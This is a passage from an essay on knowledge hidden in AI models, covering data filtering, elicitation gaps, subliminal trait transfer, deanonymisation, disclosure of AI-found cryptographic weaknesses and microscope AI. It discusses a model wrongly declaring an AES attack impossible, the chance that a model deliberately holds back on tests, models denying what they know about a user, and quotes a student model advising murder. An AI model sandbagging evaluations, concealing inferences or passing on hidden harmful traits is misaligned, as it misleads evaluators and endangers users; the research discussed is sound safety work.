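Recent attempts at filtering have worked better than these examples suggest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on questions about the deleted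 subjects. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects and resisted relearning the deleted material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it.

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medicine, a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject, without removing biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also became more effective as the models grew. It should have become less effective if larger models were much better at filling in what the filter had removed.

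These results are consistent with the city experiments because the amount of evidence left in the text was very different. A filter that removes medicine as a whole removes the case reports along with the statements, whereas the city experiments left every hint in. A real filter would leave an amount of evidence somewhere between the two. Suppose that 500,000 passages bear on a fact and a filter misses 1% of them. The remaining 5,000 would be five times the threshold of 1,000 examples assumed earlier, while a filter that missed 0.1% would leave only 500.

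Filters meant to remove text about a subject are most likely to miss hints that don't appear to be about it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some highly influential tokens could pass unnoticed for this reason. They warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filters miss.

Neither study tested inference directly, because the questions were mostly about facts that the deleted text had stated. A direct test would compare three models: one trained on everything, one trained without the statements, and one trained without the statements or the hints. It would also let the models reason at length, since a strong model might work out a deleted fact from general science that no developer would want to remove. Filtering the training text also can't stop a model from using what it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered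 well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

Developers who filter more aggressively remove more dangerous content, but they also lose data that helps with general abilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes this tradeoff and proposes training a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in a particular set of parameters, which developers can then erase. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. As models grew, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into other parameters. But developers still have to choose the subject in advance, which they can't do for a danger that nobody has noticed.

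### What a failed test can show

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, in which developers take a model that has learned a dangerous subject and train it to scramble its activations whenever the subject comes up. At first, this seemed to work about as well as filtering. After a little more training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, the filtered models still couldn't answer the questions, but the circuit-broken ones quickly regained the ability. Circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge without removing it, and the first test could not distinguish between the two.

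Evaluators therefore try to draw an ability out before they conclude that a model lacks it. The elicitation gap is the difference this makes:

gap = best score after elicitation − score when simply asked

O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved examples in the prompt, searched for changes to the activations that made models answer correctly, and fine-tuned the models on relevant text. They point out that these methods give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get. The true gap is unknown, because someone may always find a better method.

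An attacker can find a capability that an evaluator missed just by trying more times. If a model succeeds at a task on 2% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 10 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, while an attacker who makes 100 has an 87% chance.

How quickly a model recovers an ability can also suggest whether it still had the underlying knowledge. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a kind of post-training meant to remove that knowledge. To catch up with an ordinary model, the unlearned model needed a thirteenth as much medical text as the most thoroughly filtered model. Its loss fell almost immediately, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. But fast recovery doesn't show whether a model had been withholding the knowledge or failing to express it, because a little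 training can correct both.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) includes a clear case of a first test that missed an ability. A researcher asked the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Claude answered that this was impossible, because so many people had already studied AES. The researcher replied that models tend to assume this and need a lot of prompting. Claude then found new ideas for attacking a simplified version with 6 rounds of scrambling. The researcher suggested moving on to 7 rounds and sent three more short messages, one of them telling Claude not to switch to another cipher. After three days, Claude had the main idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. (The full cipher has 10 rounds and remains secure.)

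An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have reported that the model could not do this. Claude wrote about a billion tokens while finding and refining the attack, so it had not just recalled it. The evaluator would therefore have missed an ability to discover the attack, rather than a stored fact. Anthropic's account does not suggest that Claude was withholding anything. It may have been repeating what cryptographers usually write about AES, much as Cotra suspected GPT-3 of repeating bad health advice from the internet.

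However, a model that was deliberately holding back could have written the same refusal, and encouragement might not have changed its response. Rewarding success in training would not help if the model never tried, because there would be no success to reward. For familiar tasks, evaluators can instead train the model to imitate correct answers, but nobody can write those answers if no person has the ability.

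Evaluators who can't measure an ability exactly can sensibly add a safety margin based on how much extra effort has raised the scores of earlier models. However, a margin calculated from familiar tests might have been far too small for AES, where Claude went from refusing to try to beating the published record within days.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Models can also learn from patterns that their developers can't see in the data. In a study released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the teacher, to prefer a particular animal or tree, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They trained another copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on those numbers alone. The student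 mentioned its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

The same thing happened when the teacher wrote computer code. Harmful tendencies also passed to the student, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. One student model told a user who was fed up with her husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used as the title of its article.

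The transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, and Cloud's team gave a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that both start with the same parameters and that acquiring a trait shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output on the number prompts changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first small step is

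step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The product of this step with the teacher's own shift is

Δ · step = η |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Learning the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, and the shift towards owls may come along with the rest. If the two models start with different parameters, this argument no longer applies. It also fits the owl experiment only loosely, because there a prompt gave the teacher its preference.

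In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the starting point matters. They used versions of a small model, Pythia-160M, that differed in their initial parameters, the order of their training text, or both. They counted a transfer only when a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students, in percentage points |
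|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial parameters | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but the effect is far weaker without one. Tang and colleagues also identified part of the signal by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had started a sequence with each number. These still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in a larger family called OLMo. A person reading the sequences would notice nothing, but someone who counted the numbers could find part of the pattern. The regularity is real, but the student can learn from it only about its teacher, not about the outside world.

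Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on (LoRA). Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, saw the same contrast when they trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and the fully trained student did so 3% of the time. But with far more data, full training also transferred the preference, and Tang and colleagues observed this in a small model too, so the effect is not just an artifact of LoRA.

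Feng and colleagues suggest that limits on training favour simple explanations of the data. A model may be able to fit thousands of number sequences more simply through a single shift towards cats than by memorising them. If so, some methods that developers use to limit how much fine-tuning changes a model could strengthen hidden transfer.

Another finding by Nief and colleagues matters more for testing. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that identified the model as ChatGPT. With the same instruction in place, 97.9% of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. The figure fell to 13.0% with no instruction and to 0.9% when the instruction identified the model as Qwen, another company's model. An evaluator who used the wrong instruction would have missed the preference, even without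 any deliberate concealment.

The traits in these experiments are very simple, which limits how worrying the results are. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked on only one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. Developers can also reduce the risk, though not eliminate it, by generating training data with a model unrelated to the student. In a variant that Feng and colleagues describe, the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of writing numbers, and its preferences reached unrelated models even after filtering. People who later read those answers could often find traces of the preference that the filter had missed.

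### When narrow training spreads

Developers who can read all their training data may still not foresee what a model will learn from it. For example, models trained to write insecure code have given harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One hypothesis is that they inferred malicious intent from the code and generalised it. No single example states that intent, so this would be another case of a model combining scattered hints.

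*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* tested whether such effects can be predicted. One copy of a Qwen model was trained on 98 examples of supporting teams from coastal American states, and another on 99 examples of supporting teams from the South. The coastal copy was expected to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative, but both changed in similar ways, with no clear political direction. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, whereas the original model almost always gave 9.

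Some of these answers may have been noise, since the models often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense when asked to explain them. The models may also have learned only to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do. The experiment is small, but it shows how hard it is to predict what a model will learn from a hundred harmless sentences.

### Working out who wrote something

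People who write anonymously rely partly on nobody having the time to put together the clues they leave. A language model can do that cheaply. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information, and ordinary remarks supply them quickly. If someone's posts reveal a city of 800,000 people, an occupation that one person in 1,000 has, a year of birth (about one in 60) and their sex, the number of candidates falls to

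8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/60 × 1/2 ≈ 7

This assumes the clues are independent, which they often aren't. Still, none of them alone would identify the writer, and the writer may never have stated any of them outright.

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this on real Reddit profiles. The best model, GPT-4, inferred traits such as location, income and sex with about 85% accuracy on its first guess and 95% within three. People had labelled these profiles by reading them, so the test mainly showed that a model could do the same work far faster. The earlier experiment on blog posts showed more than speed, because the model was much better than human readers at telling which of two posts a man had written.

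Identifying a particular person is harder than guessing a trait. In early 2026, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported a system of language models that matched pseudonymous accounts to one another. When tuned so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, it found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. These figures depend on how many people the system searches. A much larger population would produce more false matches, and a wrong identification could seriously harm someone.

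Developers can train assistants to refuse to guess who wrote a text, but a model that refuses may still infer the author's identity and use it elsewhere. In the experiment with planted secrets, models answered questions as if the user were a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. An ordinary assistant might similarly adjust its advice to a trait the user never mentioned, without deliberately concealing that it had done so, and the user would have no reason to ask.

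### Discoveries that are dangerous to publish

Sometimes a model discovers something that could do harm if everyone knew it. This became a practical problem in 2026, when models began to find mathematical weaknesses in encryption.

The first prominent case involved HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who did not specialise in this kind of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but had not shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one, which cut the expected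 work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to attack.

Claude found the weakness after surveying the literature and doing a great deal of reasoning and computing. This shows that published mathematics and a strong model were enough to find it, but it isn't evidence that Claude had stored the weakness during training.

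This discovery was fairly safe to publish because nobody was using HAWK yet. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28, and PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that anyone could check the attack by running the code to see whether it recovered keys. The AES result was harder to verify, and two researchers at Anthropic spent nearly a month checking it. Green also thought the timing was good because the world is already moving to new kinds of encryption and needs to know which ones to trust (quoted in Willison, 2026).

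In a joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect the new US standards designed for quantum computers and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the details, and they are not publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

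According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the government had asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The best argument for a pause is that no one can steal a discovery that a laboratory hasn't made.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, with time to repair systems before the details come out, but argues against slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products,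 which the article discloses.

Much depends on how long it would take someone else to find the same weaknesses. Secrecy protects a message only if

time to replace the encryption + time the message must stay secret < time until an attacker finds the weakness

The second term matters because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. If a hospital needs a year to change its systems and its records must stay private for ten years, it needs the weakness to stay hidden for eleven. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that others may soon do the same and supports Goldwasser's view. But both used unreleased models that few others can match, so a short pause might have given defenders useful time.

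Even a careful announcement, like the joint statement, tells readers that some improvement on widely used encryption is possible. Claude's first obstacle with AES was its belief that no improvement was possible. The companies seem to have judged that persuading people to replace the old systems justified revealing that improvement was possible. That seems right to me only in the sense that the warning is useless unless people hear it.

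Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks. The safeguards would leave the models' underlying ability in place. Filtering the training text would be a poor alternative, because the attacks depend on ordinary mathematics.

### Learning from a model without letting it act

The same hidden knowledge could make AI safer to use. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal that became known as microscope AI. It was based on the views of Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the internals of neural networks. Developers would train a powerful model to make predictions but not deploy it as an agent that acts in the world. Researchers would study its internals to find out what it had learned, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions.

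Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease is a small example, since it produced a simple formula that works without the model. Even if the formula is wrong, it can't pursue a goal of its own. In principle, the approach could also help uncover knowledge that a model withholds, because reading a model's activations doesn't require the model to cooperate.

So far, though, reading a model's internals has often been less effective than asking it, as in the tests with planted secrets. Sparse autoencoders also tend to miss rare concepts, which are the most likely to be new to people. Olah expected models to become easier to understand as they learned clearer concepts, but thought very capable ones might eventually use concepts too unfamiliar for people to follow. Even the chess grandmasters, who had played the game all their lives, only partly learned AlphaZero's ideas.

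Agents are also more useful than microscope AI for most purposes. A company that wants software written would gain little from a description of how a model writes software, and a developer that only studied its models would lose customers to one that deployed them. Microscope AI is more plausible for questions where an answer is valuable by itself, such as what causes a disease. Someone still has to confirm the answer with experiments, though, and an agent might do that faster.

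Keeping the model from acting would not make all of its knowledge safe either. If researchers had found the weaknesses in internet encryption by examining a model's activations, they would still have had to decide whom to tell.
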